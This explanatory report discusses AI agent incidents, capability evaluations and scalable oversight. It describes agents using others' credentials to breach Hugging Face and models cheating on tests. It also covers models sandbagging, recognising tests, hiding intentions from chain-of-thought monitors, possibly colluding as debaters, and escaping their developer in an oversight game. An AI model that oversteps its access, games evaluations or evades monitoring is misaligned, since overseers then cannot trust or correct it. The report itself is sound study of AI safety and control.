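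A more serious problem is that detection lag can be measured only for incidents that someone has detected. Suppose agents cause ten incidents, and developers discover five of them after ten days each and never discover the others. The average measured lag is then ten days, although developers missed half of the incidents. OpenAI's investigation found an incident that had previously gone unnoticed. On 26 May, agents in an unrelated experiment had used other people's exposed credentials to write files to Hugging Face. OpenAI has found no evidence linking this to the July attack.

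Estimating how often AI agents misbehave requires a count of all the runs checked, including those where nothing went wrong. The UK AI Security Institute, a government body that tests AI models, has such a count for 122 runs that it monitored, but that is a small sample for detecting rare events. If a kind of misbehaviour appeared in none of the 122 runs, it could still happen in about 2.4% of runs, since the chance of seeing none at that rate is 0.976^122, or about 5%. Among 30,000 agents, 2.4% would be 720, roughly as many as attacked Hugging Face.

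### Changes since the incidents

OpenAI has extended its chain-of-thought monitoring to the training and testing of its most capable models, and aims to cover every use where a model has access to tools. The Stack's *OpenAI took a two-week break from training new models to improve safety* reports that the company expanded this coverage during a pause in training. The monitoring software looks for signs such as deception, sabotage or attempts to get around security.

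OpenAI aims to notify staff within 30 minutes after the software detects something worrying, and the most severe alerts page someone at any hour. If staff cannot establish within another 30 minutes that it was a false alarm, OpenAI expects them to pause the activity. Together these steps would take about an hour, well under the 13 hours that the agents needed at Hugging Face. However, that hour excludes the time before the software detects the problem, which was the longest part of the detection lag in the Medicare and Anthropic cases.

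The new default may matter more than the speed. On 27 June, the on-call staff could let the test continue because nobody had shown that it was dangerous. Under the new rule, they could have continued it only by showing that the alert was false, which they could not have done.

OpenAI says its current monitoring would have paged its security team more than a day before the agents breached Hugging Face. That is encouraging, but the agents set up the new message board about 60 hours before the breach, so the page could have come as much as 36 hours after they started. OpenAI also made this assessment after studying the incident closely, and the monitoring might do worse on misbehaviour that nobody has seen before.

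Staff must also be able to find every run they want to stop. By 23 July OpenAI believed it had shut down everything that used the family of models behind the attack, but it found another version still running and shut it down on 29 July. It is now developing tools to find and halt tests across the company, and a way to end them automatically if nobody answers a page.

The agents did most of their damage over a weekend. Hugging Face has since changed its alerts so that a serious warning reaches a responder within minutes on any day of the week.

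OpenAI's report sets targets for response times but gives no measurements since the changes and no false-alarm rate for the new monitoring. The Medicare case shows little improvement in notification. The Australian government was not notified until September, at least ten days after OpenAI found out and two weeks after OpenAI published its plans. In those plans, OpenAI promises to clarify who coordinates notification but sets no deadline for it. The government may have had no reason to check its own records until it was notified.

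## What tests and inspection reveal about an AI system

Catching a harmful action after it happens, as Hugging Face did, cannot prevent the first harm, so developers also try to predict how an AI system will behave. They can test what it does, read its chain of thought, or examine the calculations inside it. In each case, they must infer what the system will do later from what they have seen so far.

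### Tests of behaviour

A behavioural test gives a system a task and records what it does. Some tests measure capability, which is what the system can do when it tries, and others measure propensity, which is what it tends to do when it has a choice. After the Hugging Face attack, OpenAI built a propensity test that gives a model a difficult or impossible task and checks whether it goes beyond its authorised target. OpenAI's *GPT-6 Astra* reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, an earlier model, did so 48% of the time without its production safeguards, and that GPT-6 Astra never did.

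Astra stayed within bounds in those trials. That result applies to other situations only if they resemble the test and Astra wasn't behaving better because it suspected it was being tested. OpenAI modelled the test on an incident that had already happened, so the result is better evidence against a repeat than against a new kind of misbehaviour.

A model that passes a capability test can usually do the task, unless it cheated. A failure is harder to interpret, because the task may be too hard, the testers may have given the model poor tools or too little time, or the model may have deliberately underperformed, which researchers call sandbagging.

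### METR's time horizon

METR's time horizon is the best-known measure of what AI agents can do. *Measuring AI Ability to Complete Long Software Tasks* (2025) introduced it as the time a human expert needs for tasks that a model completes half the time. The horizon measures task difficulty, so a model with a two-hour horizon can't necessarily work alone for two hours, and it usually finishes a two-hour task much faster than a person would.

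METR's *Task-Completion Time Horizons of Frontier AI Models* explains the calculation. METR pays skilled people to attempt most of the tasks and takes an average (the geometric mean) of the times of those who succeed. An agent then attempts each task six times, and METR fits a curve that relates its chance of success to the human time. The curve can be written as

chance of success = 1 / (1 + (*t* / *h*)^*b*)

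where *t* is the human time, *h* is the 50% horizon, and *b* sets how steeply success falls as tasks get longer. When *t* equals *h*, the chance is one half.

If *h* is two hours and *b* is 1, the agent reaches 80% success on tasks a quarter as long, or 30 minutes, and 99% success on tasks 1/99 as long, or about 73 seconds. Someone deciding whether to leave an agent unsupervised might well care more about the 99% figure than the 50% one. METR doesn't publish a 99% figure, because measuring it accurately would require many more tasks, most of them very short.

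In 2025 the best models had time horizons of around 110 minutes, and the figure had doubled about every seven months since 2019. But the scale is uneven. *On the estimation and validity of AI time horizons* (Fithian, 2026) reanalysed results from 228 tasks and 26 AI systems and found that tasks taking people between 2 and 30 minutes are almost equally hard for AI. Extending a time horizon from 3 minutes to 30 is therefore much easier than extending it from 30 minutes to 5 hours, although both are tenfold increases.

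By May 2026 METR's test was nearly too easy for the best models, and METR added a warning that measurements above 16 hours were unreliable. The test estimates the task length, in human working time, at which a model's success rate falls to 50%, but only 5 of its 228 tasks took people 16 hours or longer. When a model completes almost all the shorter tasks, the estimate depends on those five and on the assumed shape of the curve relating success rate to task length. Solving one more of the five would raise the model's success rate on the longest tasks by 20 percentage points.

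Estimates of a model's time horizon, the length of task it can complete half the time, are less reliable when the model cheats. When METR tested GPT-5.6 Sol in June 2026, it estimated a horizon of 11.3 hours under the strictest treatment of cheating, 71 hours under another, and more than 270 hours under the most lenient. Suppose a model attempts a long task ten times, solving it honestly four times, cheating four times and failing twice. Its success rate is 40% if cheating counts as failure, 67% if the tester discards the cheating attempts (4 out of 6), and 80% if cheating counts as success. The first rate puts the model's horizon below the length of this task, and the other two put it above.

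None of the three treatments is obviously right. A model that cheats hasn't shown that it can do the task, but it may have been able to. An overseer would also want to know about the cheating, because it shows that the model looks for ways around hard tasks.

METR has since added much longer and more open-ended tasks to its tests, according to Newsroom America's *METR's Updated Time Horizon Plot Shows AI Gains Continue on Verifiable Tasks* (2026). Kinniment, Shetty and colleagues (2026) published new results on 20 November in *AI R&D-relevant model capabilities are improving rapidly*, and they still describe capabilities as getting harder to measure. Faisal (2026), relying on a report in The Information, writes in *AI Can Now Finish a Week's Worth of Human Work* that GPT-6 Astra can complete tasks that take a person about a working week, and that the length of tasks AI can complete is doubling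 every 3.6 months.

If those figures are about right, using longer tasks will solve the problem only briefly. A horizon of 40 hours that doubles every four months would double six times in two years, reaching 2,560 hours. A person working 40 hours a week would need 64 weeks to attempt one task of that length. METR could estimate the time instead of measuring it, but then the scale would depend on guesses about work that nobody had done.

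Changing the tasks also makes it harder to compare new models with old ones. METR's *Time Horizon 1.1* (2026), an earlier expansion of the test, re-estimated the horizons of only 14 of the 33 models that already had them, partly because some of the others were no longer available.

### Benchmarks and real work

The time horizon can also overstate what models do in ordinary use. OpenAI's *Research acceleration* (2026) estimates that agents completed 46% of the company's own two-to-four-hour research tasks without help in October, up from 23% in March. A model with a time horizon of a working week should complete nearly all tasks this short. The writer Ramez Naam, in *The Most Important Charts in AI are Wrong*, calculates that agents succeed 80% of the time only on tasks of about 9 minutes at Google and, after allowing for unclear requests and faulty tools, 16 minutes at OpenAI. Estimates based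 on benchmarks are 41 and 33 times as long, respectively.

In *How good are Fable 5.2 and GPT-6.2 Astra at real work?*, Hong (2026) tested six models on real tasks from Epoch AI, a research organisation that tracks AI progress. None met the standard Epoch AI expects of an employee. The six included GPT-6.2 Astra, which OpenAI launched on 17 November (IBTimes UK, *OpenAI Launches GPT-6.2 Astra and Sol in ChatGPT Work*, 2026).

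The kind of task probably explains much of the gap. The tasks behind METR's published horizons are self-contained, and a computer can score them. METR also compares models with people new to the material, who take longer than people who know the project. Real work often depends on context and judgement. For its November update, METR asked models to design new AI evaluations, and Newsroom America reports that METR's staff considered none of the evaluations useful.

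Naam's argument is a good reason to doubt forecasts that extend METR's trend directly to whole jobs. It is less reassuring about safety, because some of the most harmful tasks resemble those in the benchmark. An agent that breaks into a server can check whether it has succeeded without a manager reviewing its work. For such tasks, the longer horizons may be more accurate.

### Evaluation awareness

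Harder tasks don't help if a model behaves differently when it thinks it is being tested. In a 2025 study, OpenAI and Apollo Research, an organisation that tests AI models for deception, measured how often a model's chain of thought mentioned that it was probably being tested. The rate rose from 2% to 20.6% during an experimental training run.

This figure counts only the awareness that the model wrote down. The true figure could be higher, since a model may recognise a test without mentioning it. Some of the increase could also reflect a greater tendency to write down suspicions the model already had. The study also found evidence that this awareness affected the models' behaviour, as they misbehaved covertly less often when they believed they were in a test than when they did not.

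In one study, researchers trained OpenAI's o3 model to avoid covert misbehaviour, and the rate of such behaviour in their tests fell from 13% to 0.4%. But they couldn't rule out that part of the fall came from the model recognising that it was being tested.

Suppose a tester runs 50 trials and sees no misbehaviour. An unsafe model that never recognised a test and misbehaved in 10% of trials would pass all 50 with probability 0.9^50, or about 0.5%, so the result would be strong evidence that the model was not unsafe in this way. If the unsafe model instead recognised 80% of the tests and behaved well in those, it would misbehave in only 2% of all trials (0.2 × 0.1) and pass all 50 with probability 0.98^50, or about 36%. If it recognised every test, it would always pass, and no number of trials would help the tester distinguish it from a safe model.

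The 2026 Singapore Consensus (Bengio, Kankanhalli and colleagues, 2026) sets out research priorities from more than 100 contributors across 13 countries. It describes abilities and behaviour that undermine control as a major practical challenge for safety testing, and calls for evaluations that still work when a model can detect that it is being tested.

One approach is to make tests more realistic. OpenAI ran Astra in a simulation of more than 54,000 tasks that its staff had given to Codex, its programming agent. Tasks taken from real use should be harder to recognise as tests than invented ones. This approach works well for ordinary misbehaviour but less well for catastrophic actions, because testers can't give a model a real chance to cause a catastrophe. They have to fake at least part of the situation, and a more capable model is more likely to notice. Wiener's machines that could learn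 about nuclear war only from war games had a similar problem.

### What a chain of thought shows

A chain of thought can reveal a model's plan before the model acts on it. Current language models produce text in small pieces and do a limited amount of computation for each piece. To solve a long problem, a model usually has to write down intermediate results and read them back, much as a person uses paper for long multiplication. If a harmful plan is long enough to require this, some of its steps should appear in the text.

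In a 2025 experiment by Bowen Baker and colleagues at OpenAI, a model learned to cheat on programming tasks and often said so in its chain of thought. A weaker model caught 95% of the cheating when it could read the chain of thought, and 60% when it saw only the actions. The chain of thought also helps people interpret other tests. METR's *Progress Report* (2025) says that an automated review of GPT-5's reasoning uncovered many cases of cheating and helped METR judge that the model was unlikely to be sandbagging.

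Both uses depend on the text reflecting what determines the model's behaviour, which it doesn't always do. In another 2025 experiment, researchers at Anthropic added hints about the answer to test questions. When Claude 3.7 Sonnet used a hint, it mentioned the hint only 25% of the time. Using a hint takes very little reasoning, even when the question is hard, so the model may not have needed to write that step down.

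Models can also complete increasingly long tasks without writing down their reasoning. *Estimating GPT-6 Astra's no-CoT Time Horizon* gives a rough estimate that Astra, with no written reasoning, can complete half of the tasks that take a person 15 to 40 minutes. The estimate is uncertain because Astra solved nearly all the tasks in the test. The same researchers had predicted, from data up to April 2026, that models might pass 7 minutes by 2028. A monitor that relies on the chain of thought could miss a harmful plan that takes a person half an hour to work out, and the length of the plans it could miss seems to be growing faster than expected.

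Training can also make a chain of thought less informative. When Baker and colleagues penalised their model for writing about cheating, it cheated somewhat less at first. With more training, it cheated often again but no longer revealed its intentions, so the monitor missed most of the cheating. A developer who trains a model not to write alarming passages may therefore remove the warning and leave the behaviour. According to Gizmodo's *OpenAI Says Humans Need to Be Able to Monitor How AI Thinks*, several OpenAI researchers co-wrote a paper in mid-2025 that called chain-of-thought monitoring valuable but "fragile".

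In September 2026, OpenAI reported a decline in monitorability, which is how well a reader can detect a model's misbehaviour. OpenAI's *Safety overview* (2026) says that GPT-6 Astra is less likely than GPT-5.6 Sol to put incriminating information in its chain of thought, and better at controlling what it writes there. When OpenAI instructed Astra to avoid detection, the model could underperform in tests unnoticed, and it sometimes got past the company's monitors on sabotage tasks. The model card calls the decline "substantial", according to The Stack's *OpenAI admits "monitorability" has tumbled for its new Astra model*.

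OpenAI says these findings come largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. It also reports finding no sign that Astra hides messages inside ordinary-looking text. It considers Astra better aligned than Sol. In the simulation of Codex tasks, Astra received about half as many flags for serious misbehaviour as Sol.

The two findings are hard to separate. If a monitor catches 80% of one model's misbehaviour and 40% of the next one's, it will raise half as many flags for the second model even if both misbehave equally often. Nothing OpenAI has published suggests that monitoring got that much worse in ordinary use, and Astra also did better on the test of authorised targets, which doesn't depend on what the model writes. Astra probably does behave better, but by less than the fall in flags suggests. OpenAI concludes that it needs ways to check alignment that don't rely on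 the chain of thought.

### Looking inside the model

Interpretability is the study of the computations inside a model. Researchers can record every number that a language model calculates as it produces an answer, but it is hard to work out what the numbers represent. A common method is to find patterns of activity that appear whenever a certain concept is relevant, and then change a pattern to see whether the output changes as expected.

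In a 2025 study, Jack Lindsey and colleagues at Anthropic gave Claude 3.5 Haiku an unfinished sentence about the capital of the state containing Dallas, and it supplied "Austin". The model might have memorised a link between Dallas and Austin, or it might have worked out that Dallas is in Texas and then recalled its capital. The researchers found a pattern for Texas that was active inside the model between the question and the answer. When they replaced it with the pattern for California, the model answered "Sacramento". A memorised link between Dallas and Austin would not have produced that answer, so the model must have relied at least partly on the intermediate step.

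The same study shows why a model's own explanation can't replace this kind of inspection. To add 36 and 59, the model used one process to estimate the sum and another to work out its last digit. When asked how it got the answer, it described carrying the one. It had presumably learned that explanation from human writing, separately from learning to add.

Inspection can also help with evaluation awareness, which is a model's recognition that it is being tested. Before releasing Claude Sonnet 4.5 in 2025, Anthropic found internal patterns linked to this recognition and suppressed them during testing. The model then misbehaved somewhat more often, so the ordinary tests had made it look a little better than it was.

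These methods are much better at showing that something is present than that it is absent. Lindsey and colleagues said their approach gave satisfying insight into about a quarter of the prompts they tried, and even a prompt of a few dozen words took hours to analyse. They also studied a simplified copy of the model, which may leave out some of what the original does. An overseer who finds no pattern for deception can't conclude that the model is honest, because it may represent deception in a form nobody has identified, or only in situations nobody has examined.

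### Whether control requires understanding

People routinely control things they don't understand. Surgeons have used general anaesthetics since the 1840s, but scientists still disagree about how these drugs cause unconsciousness. Anaesthetists can control the effect anyway, because they know from long experience what a given dose does and which signs to watch.

A controller needs to predict reliably how the system will respond. Repeated observation can make this possible if future conditions resemble past ones. Understanding how the system works is most useful when they don't, or when a mistake would be too harmful to risk learning by trial and error.

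Aviation regulators expect each kind of failure that would destroy a large airliner to occur no more than about once per billion flight hours. To demonstrate that with 95% confidence by flight testing alone, a manufacturer would need about three billion hours without such a failure. A thousand aircraft flying day and night would take more than 340 years to log those hours. Engineers therefore rely on well-understood physics, tests of individual parts and backup systems.

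Tested behaviour is a reasonable basis for trust under certain conditions, and advanced AI meets them less well than medicines and aircraft do.

| Condition | Medicines and aircraft | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|
| Testing doesn't change the behaviour | A drug has the same chemistry in a trial as at home | A model may recognise the test |
| Tests resemble normal use | Doctors prescribe for known illnesses, and pilots keep within set limits | Users give agents new tasks and tools |
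| The product stays the same | Important changes need fresh approval | Developers release new models every few months |
| Failures are mostly independent | One patient's bad reaction doesn't cause another's | Copies share flaws and can work together |
| Someone can trace harm and withdraw the product | Doctors report side effects, and regulators can ground a fleet | Detection can take months, and nobody can recall a model that people have downloaded |

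Not every AI system fails all five conditions. The software that sorted mammograms in the Swedish trial did one narrow job on familiar images, and later examinations could reveal its mistakes. It makes sense to test that kind of system much as one tests a medicine. Even a general-purpose model comes closer to meeting the conditions if its developer keeps one version unchanged and limits the tools it can use.

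Some of the conditions also fail for older technologies. A design flaw can affect every aircraft of one type, which is why regulators sometimes ground them all. But drugs and aircraft do not detect that they are being tested and perform better as a result. When a model may do this, an unsafe model could pass the same tests as a safe one, so overseers need other evidence to tell them apart. Examining the model's internal workings could eventually provide that evidence. Until then, overseers can avoid having to know whether the model is safe by giving it no opportunity to do severe harm.

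Trusting an AI model without looking inside it is riskier than trusting an employee without looking inside their brain, even though people also know when someone is watching them. Employers are people too, so they start with a good idea of what people want and how they usually behave. They can give a new employee more responsibility over several years, and one dishonest employee can do only so much before a colleague notices. An AI company may give a new model to thousands of businesses within weeks of finishing it, and any hidden fault in the model will be in every copy.

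## Using AI systems to oversee stronger ones

No company can hire enough people to review everything its AI agents do, so developers already leave most of the review to other AI systems. Many researchers want to go further and have weaker AI systems oversee stronger ones, eventually including systems more capable than any person. This is the main goal of scalable oversight.

An AI monitor is fast enough to read a command before an agent runs it, and it doesn't get tired. In Anthropic's test, the automatic check stopped far more dangerous commands than people did. A weaker system may be able to oversee a stronger one when checking work is easier than doing it, but checking isn't always easier. A reviewer may need weeks to find a flaw that a programmer hid in a large program in an afternoon.

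### Debate

Geoffrey Irving, Paul Christiano and Dario Amodei, then at OpenAI, proposed debate in 2018. Two copies of an AI system receive a question and defend opposite answers. Each attacks the other's arguments, and after a few rounds a weaker judge picks the winner. The developer trains the debaters to win. The three researchers hoped honesty would be the better strategy, because a liar has to defend every part of a false story against an opponent who needs to expose only one mistake. A judge who can't assess a whole bridge design may still be able to check the one number on which the debaters disagree.

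In the first experiment in "AI Safety via Debate" (2018), the judge was a simple program that saw only six pixels of a handwritten digit. It identified 59.4% of digits from random pixels, and 88.9% when two debating programs chose the pixels. In 2024, Akbir Khan and colleagues had AI models debate questions about stories that the judges couldn't read. Human judges answered 88% of the questions correctly with the debates and 60% without them, while AI judges answered 76% with them and 48% without. These judges mainly lacked information, though, which the debaters could supply by quoting the stories.

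Debate seems to help less when the judge lacks expertise. *Humans Correct Their Judgments Through Debate, but Weaker AI Models Do Not* (2026) describes five experiments in which 507 people judged debates about scientific and technological discoveries. Their accuracy rose from 41.3% to 57.6%, a difference that would arise by chance only about 3% of the time if debate had no effect. The paper also claims a benefit on related topics, but its statistics give no real evidence of one. Weaker AI judges did not improve as people did, which is a serious drawback if they are meant to replace human judges who can't keep up.

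*Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* (2026) reaches a more optimistic conclusion about AI judges. Its judges had an easier task because they saw a proposed answer and a critic's argument, and only had to score the answer for use in training. Both results can be right, since a weak model may be poor at revising its judgment on a hard question but still able to use a specific criticism.

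### Recursive assistance

With recursive assistance, a person judges work too large or difficult to judge alone by getting help with the parts. Suppose an AI system writes a 100,000-line program. The person splits the review into questions, such as whether the program stores passwords safely, and gives each one to an AI assistant, which can split a hard question further. The person then combines the answers into a verdict. The developer uses many such verdicts to train a stronger system, which becomes an assistant in the next round.

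In 2021, OpenAI researchers had a model summarise books by summarising short passages and then summarising the summaries, so people could check any one step without reading the whole book. In 2022, William Saunders and colleagues, also at OpenAI, found that people spotted about 50% more flaws in a summary when they could read an AI model's criticisms of it.

It is less clear that splitting a question into parts works for judging whether a powerful AI system is safe. In *Automated alignment is harder than you think*, Bowkis, Buhl and colleagues at the UK AI Security Institute (2026) point out that some parts of a difficult judgement are themselves difficult. For example, experts may disagree about how much an experiment on a small model reveals about a much larger one. Splitting the question still helps if each part is easier than the whole, but Bowkis and colleagues say nobody knows how often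 that is true in safety research.

### Weak-to-strong training

Debate and recursive assistance are ways to improve the overseer's judgement, while weak-to-strong training is a way to get a good model even when that judgement is poor. A weak model labels examples, for instance by marking answers right or wrong, and makes some mistakes. The developer then trains a stronger model on these labels instead of the true ones. *From Linear to Nonlinear* (2025) sets out this procedure formally. The stronger model can become more accurate than its teacher because it has already learned much about the subject. The labels mostly show it which task to do, and the correct pattern may be easier to learn than the teacher's scattered mistakes.

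Researchers measure success by how much of the gap between the teacher and an ideally trained student the method recovers:

gap recovered = (student − teacher) / (ceiling − teacher)

In 2023, Collin Burns and colleagues at OpenAI introduced a method that trains a stronger model, the student, on labels from a weaker one, the teacher. They trained GPT-4 on labels from a model about as capable as GPT-2, and on language tasks GPT-4 came close to the level of GPT-3.5. The results can be measured by how much of the gap between the teacher's accuracy and the accuracy the student would reach with true labels is recovered. If the teacher is right 60% of the time, the student 75%, and the same student would reach 90% with true labels, the method has recovered (75 − 60) / (90 − 60) = 0.5 of the gap.

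*Weak-to-Strong Generalization under Distribution Shifts* (Jeon, Sobotka and colleagues, 2025) found that the basic method fails when new examples differ from those in training, and that the student often does worse than its teachers. The paper's remedy combines several weak teachers and learns how much weight to give each. It beat other methods by more than 30% on unfamiliar examples. *Trust Functions* (2026) reports a nearly lossless method that learns when to trust the weak teacher.

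These improvements are real, but researchers measured them on tasks whose answers they knew. If a model were more capable than any person, perhaps nobody would know the answers needed to calculate the gap.

### How oversight changes as the gap grows

In *Scaling Laws For Scalable Oversight* (2025), Engels, Baek and colleagues tried to measure how much harder oversight gets as the overseen system becomes more capable than its overseer. They had 14 language models play games against each other, in which one side, the "Guard", was the overseer and the other, the "Houdini", tried to defeat oversight.

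They scored the models with Elo ratings, which chess players use to turn wins and losses into a number. If *G* is the overseer's rating at the game and *H* is the opponent's, then

overseer's chance of winning = 1 / (1 + 10^((*H* − *G*)/400))

An overseer with the same rating as its opponent has a 50% chance of winning. That chance rises to about 91% when the overseer is 400 points ahead and falls to about 9% when it is 400 points behind. Each model received one rating as an overseer and another as an opponent, because a model may be better at hiding things than at finding them.

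Engels and colleagues then compared these ratings with the models' general ratings from Chatbot Arena, a website where people vote for the better of two models' answers. They propose that a graph of game skill against general ability has three straight pieces. The line is flat at first, because a model below some level of general ability can't play the game at all, so small gains don't help. Above that level, skill rises steadily. If the slope is 0.5, 100 more points of general ability add 50 points of skill at the game. The line goes flat again once the model plays as well as possible, like a perfect player of noughts and crosses. All three pieces appeared when the models wrote programs to play a simple counting game.

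The table gives the estimated success of nested oversight in each of the four oversight games. In nested oversight, a trusted model oversees a stronger model, which then oversees an even stronger one. The final model is 400 points above the first overseer in general ability.

| Game | Overseer's task | Opponent's task | Estimated success |
|---|---|---|---|
| Mafia | Five villagers discuss and vote on who the secret killer is | Hide among the villagers while eliminating them | 13.5% |
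| Debate | Judge which side is right after three rounds | Two debaters argue for opposite answers | 51.7% |
| Backdoor Code | Spot a hidden flaw in a program | Add a flaw that passes the usual tests but fails on a chosen input | 10.0% |
| Wargames | Stop a simulated AI from escaping its developer | Play that AI, gain trust and escape | 9.4% |

Debate's 51.7% success rate is hardly better than guessing, since a judge who flips a coin is right 50% of the time. Debate looks much better than the other three games, and *Debate Helps Weak Judges Reward Stronger Models* cites it as the most successful of the four, but random players almost never win the other games.

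How quickly each side improves matters more for the future than these percentages. In Mafia, overseers gained more from general ability than opponents did, and in Debate and Wargames the opponents hardly improved. In Backdoor Code, the opponents gained faster because smarter models more often managed to write a flaw that worked, not because they hid their flaws better. The overseer was about as likely to catch a working flaw as before.

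The estimates are tentative because Engels and colleagues tested only single steps and calculated what a chain of them would achieve. The 14 models covered a range of just 274 points, so estimates for a 400-point gap rely on extending the fitted lines beyond any pair that played. The models date from early 2025 or before, and nobody has checked whether the lines stayed straight for the far more capable models released since.

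### Why the number of steps matters

A chain succeeds only if every step does. A simplified example with invented numbers shows why adding steps can help, and why adding too many can hurt. In this example, each point of general ability adds one point of skill for both sides, and the task gives the overseer a 400-point advantage. The overseer must oversee a system 400 points above it in general ability.

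In one step, the system's extra ability cancels the overseer's advantage, which leaves an even contest and a 50% chance. With two steps of 200 points, each overseer is still 200 points ahead:

1 / (1 + 10^(−200/400)) = 1 / (1 + 0.316) = about 76%

Both steps succeed with probability 0.76 × 0.76, or about 58%.

| Steps | Gap at each step | Overseer's remaining advantage | Success of each step | Success of the chain |
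|---|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | 400 | 0 | 50% | 50% |
| 2 | 200 | 200 | 76% | 58% |
| 4 | 100 | 300 | 85% | 52% |
| 8 | 50 | 350 | 88% | 37% |

Shorter steps are easier, but even a step of almost zero length has at most a 91% chance of success, which is the chance that a 400-point advantage gives. Each extra step can also fail, and beyond two steps in this example, the added risk outweighs the benefit.

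Without the 400-point advantage, splitting the chain into more steps makes it less likely to succeed. A single step would succeed 9% of the time, while two steps would each succeed 24% of the time, so both would succeed only about 6% of the time. Nested oversight therefore helps only on tasks where the overseer already has an advantage.

Engels and colleagues also consider what happens if developers repeat the whole process every four months and any failure means permanent loss of control. If each round has a 58% chance of success, the chance of still being in control would fall to one half in about five months. At 99%, it would take about 23 years. They compare such risks with the US target for nuclear reactors, which is less than a 1 in 10,000 chance of core damage per year.

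### What the chain takes for granted

Multiplying the steps' success rates assumes that the steps succeed or fail independently. If whatever makes the first step succeed also makes the second succeed, the two-step chain could succeed as often as 76% of the time. But an overseer that comes out of the first step slightly flawed may do worse in the second than its rating suggests.

Shared mistakes do more damage when developers use several AI overseers as backups for each other. If two monitors each miss 10% of harmful actions independently, both miss only 1%, but if the second misses half of what the first missed, both miss 5%. *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models* (2025) finds that language models tend to make the same mistakes, especially if they are accurate or come from the same developer. *Great Models Think Alike and this Undermines AI Oversight* (2025) finds that models' mistakes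 become more similar as the models become more capable, and that AI judges give higher scores to models that resemble them. Choosing a monitor from another company can help, but it will help less if models' mistakes keep becoming more similar.

The same problem affects evidence. Bowkis and colleagues imagine ten AI-written papers that each suggest a new model is safe but all rely on one theory of how models behave. Suppose the papers together would reduce the estimated risk from 50% to 0.1% if the theory is right and leave it at 50% if the theory is wrong. If the theory has a 20% chance of being wrong, the risk is 0.8 × 0.1% + 0.2 × 50%, or about 10%. Someone who treats the papers as independent will underestimate the risk a hundredfold, even though no paper contains a mistake of its own.

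A chain also needs honest overseers. Debate works only if the debaters really oppose each other, and Engels and colleagues acknowledge that advanced debaters might cooperate to deceive the judge. The attack on Hugging Face, in which about 700 agents worked together, makes this possibility harder to dismiss. Even honest overseers may not be enough. Bowkis and colleagues argue that training AI researchers to win human approval leaves in place the errors that people are least likely to notice. Some of these may be errors that no human would make, such as naming a file "scheming_test.py" where the model under test can read it.

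The games are also much simpler than real oversight. Their backdoors had to fool only automated tests and an AI reviewer, and were often obvious to people. In Wargames, models described how they would escape but didn't have to do it. A model that can describe a convincing escape can't necessarily carry one out, so these opponents could be stronger or weaker than real ones.

Finally, a person has to judge whether the first model can be trusted. If that judgment is wrong, nothing later in the chain is reliable, and people remain responsible for the result. Bowkis and colleagues note that current models are often easy to catch because they tend to write down their intentions or misbehave openly. That is a reason to start now, although OpenAI's newer models already reveal less in their chain of thought.

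Supporters have reasonable replies to some of these objections. Engels and colleagues recommend choosing tasks that give the overseer a head start and reward its improvement more than the opponent's. Developers can also make each new model only slightly more capable than the last, and try again when they notice a failure. If they noticed half of the failures at each step in the two-step example and got one more attempt, the chain would succeed about 72% of the time.

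This last reply depends on failures being visible. Bowkis and colleagues worry most about a convincing but wrong assessment, because nobody would know to try again. They propose testing oversight methods on questions that experts can answer and non-experts can't, to measure how often the non-experts are confidently wrong.

### Automated alignment researchers

Anthropic has begun using AI agents to do some of this research. In *Automated Weak-to-Strong Researcher*, Wen, Qiu and colleagues gave nine Claude agents the problem of weak-to-strong training. Two of the human researchers had spent seven days tuning earlier methods and recovered 23% of the gap. The agents recovered 97% in five days, for about $18,000. They also cheated in ways none of the researchers had predicted, such as working out correct answers by changing one prediction at a time and watching the score. When the researchers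 applied one of the agents' better ideas to a production model, they found no clear improvement.

Chen, Wen and Kirchner (2026), in *Automated Researchers Can Mitigate Well-characterized Alignment Failures*, had AI agents work on ten known faults in AI models, including deception, leaking private information and telling users what they want to hear. For each fault, five agents spent up to 48 hours reading the literature, proposing and testing ways to retrain a small model, and sharing the results. The researchers barred the agents from copying a stronger model's behaviour and rejected any method that clearly damaged the small model's performance in mathematics, general knowledge or following instructions.

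The agents reduced all ten faults. The best methods also worked on tests the agents had never seen, and on models up to 4.7 times as large. Anthropic reports that the agents closed 85% of the gap to a perfect score on deception, while the proposals of six human researchers closed 20% on average.

Altogether, 28 experienced researchers submitted ideas for seven of the faults, and the agents overtook the best human idea on every one, after 6.4 hours on average. Chen and colleagues acknowledge that the comparison favours the agents. Each person had up to eight hours to develop an idea and could not improve it after seeing results, while the agents' score was the best of roughly 150 attempts. Cost may matter more than who won, since an agent cost about $4 an hour and a researcher $150.

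One part of the study comes close to a real step in a nested chain. Claude Sonnet 5 tried to correct an early version of Claude Opus 4.8, a slightly more capable model that hadn't yet gone through most of its safety training. After about 60 hours and more than 50 attempts, the corrected model scored 65% on an automated audit, compared with 72% for the version that Anthropic released. This is encouraging, but the two models were almost equal in ability, at 156 and 158 on a general index, and the audit covered only the ten faults that Sonnet 5 was trying to fix.

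A monitor found cheating in 39 of the 1,601 methods (2.4%). In most of these cases, an agent resubmitted the same model to try to get a higher score by chance. The monitor was Claude Opus 4.8, the same model that did the research in the main experiments, so it may have classified some cheating as acceptable, and the true rate could be higher.

The study is good evidence that AI agents can fix faults that people already know how to measure. Chen and colleagues don't claim much more, and they accept Bowkis's point that research without a clear score is harder to automate safely. Starting the agents from a human idea made no difference to their results, so people may now contribute more by designing tests than by suggesting ideas, since an agent can't work on a fault that nobody has thought to measure.

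### Better oversight and stronger systems

Progress in scalable oversight doesn't necessarily make AI safer. The 2026 Singapore Consensus warns that developers could use the same methods to build capabilities beyond what people can reliably monitor. For example, a developer that runs out of experts to label difficult problems could use weak-to-strong training to keep improving its model. The Consensus also notes that developers increasingly rely on AI overseers that nobody has verified.

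Suppose a new method lets overseers handle systems 200 points stronger than before with the same chance of failure. A developer could keep its current model and reduce its risk, or train one 200 points stronger and run the same risk. Companies that compete on capability have an obvious reason to choose the stronger model.

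## What makes human control meaningful

No matter how much of the checking AI systems do, people still expect a person or a company to be in charge and to answer for the result. But a person can be in charge in name only. A programmer who approves a dangerous command without reading it is formally in control of the agent that runs it, and a driver is formally in control of a car that hands back the steering a second before a crash. Both lack what is usually called "meaningful human control". Philosophers, engineers and diplomats have argued for more than a decade about what it requires.

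### The origin of the term

Article 36, a British organisation that campaigns for stricter rules on weapons, brought the term "meaningful human control" into use in 2013 in its work on British policy towards autonomous weapons. Once activated, these weapons select and attack targets without further human intervention. Article 36 wanted people to keep meaningful control over each attack. A demand for control alone would have been too easy to meet, since a soldier who presses a button whenever a light comes on also has some control.

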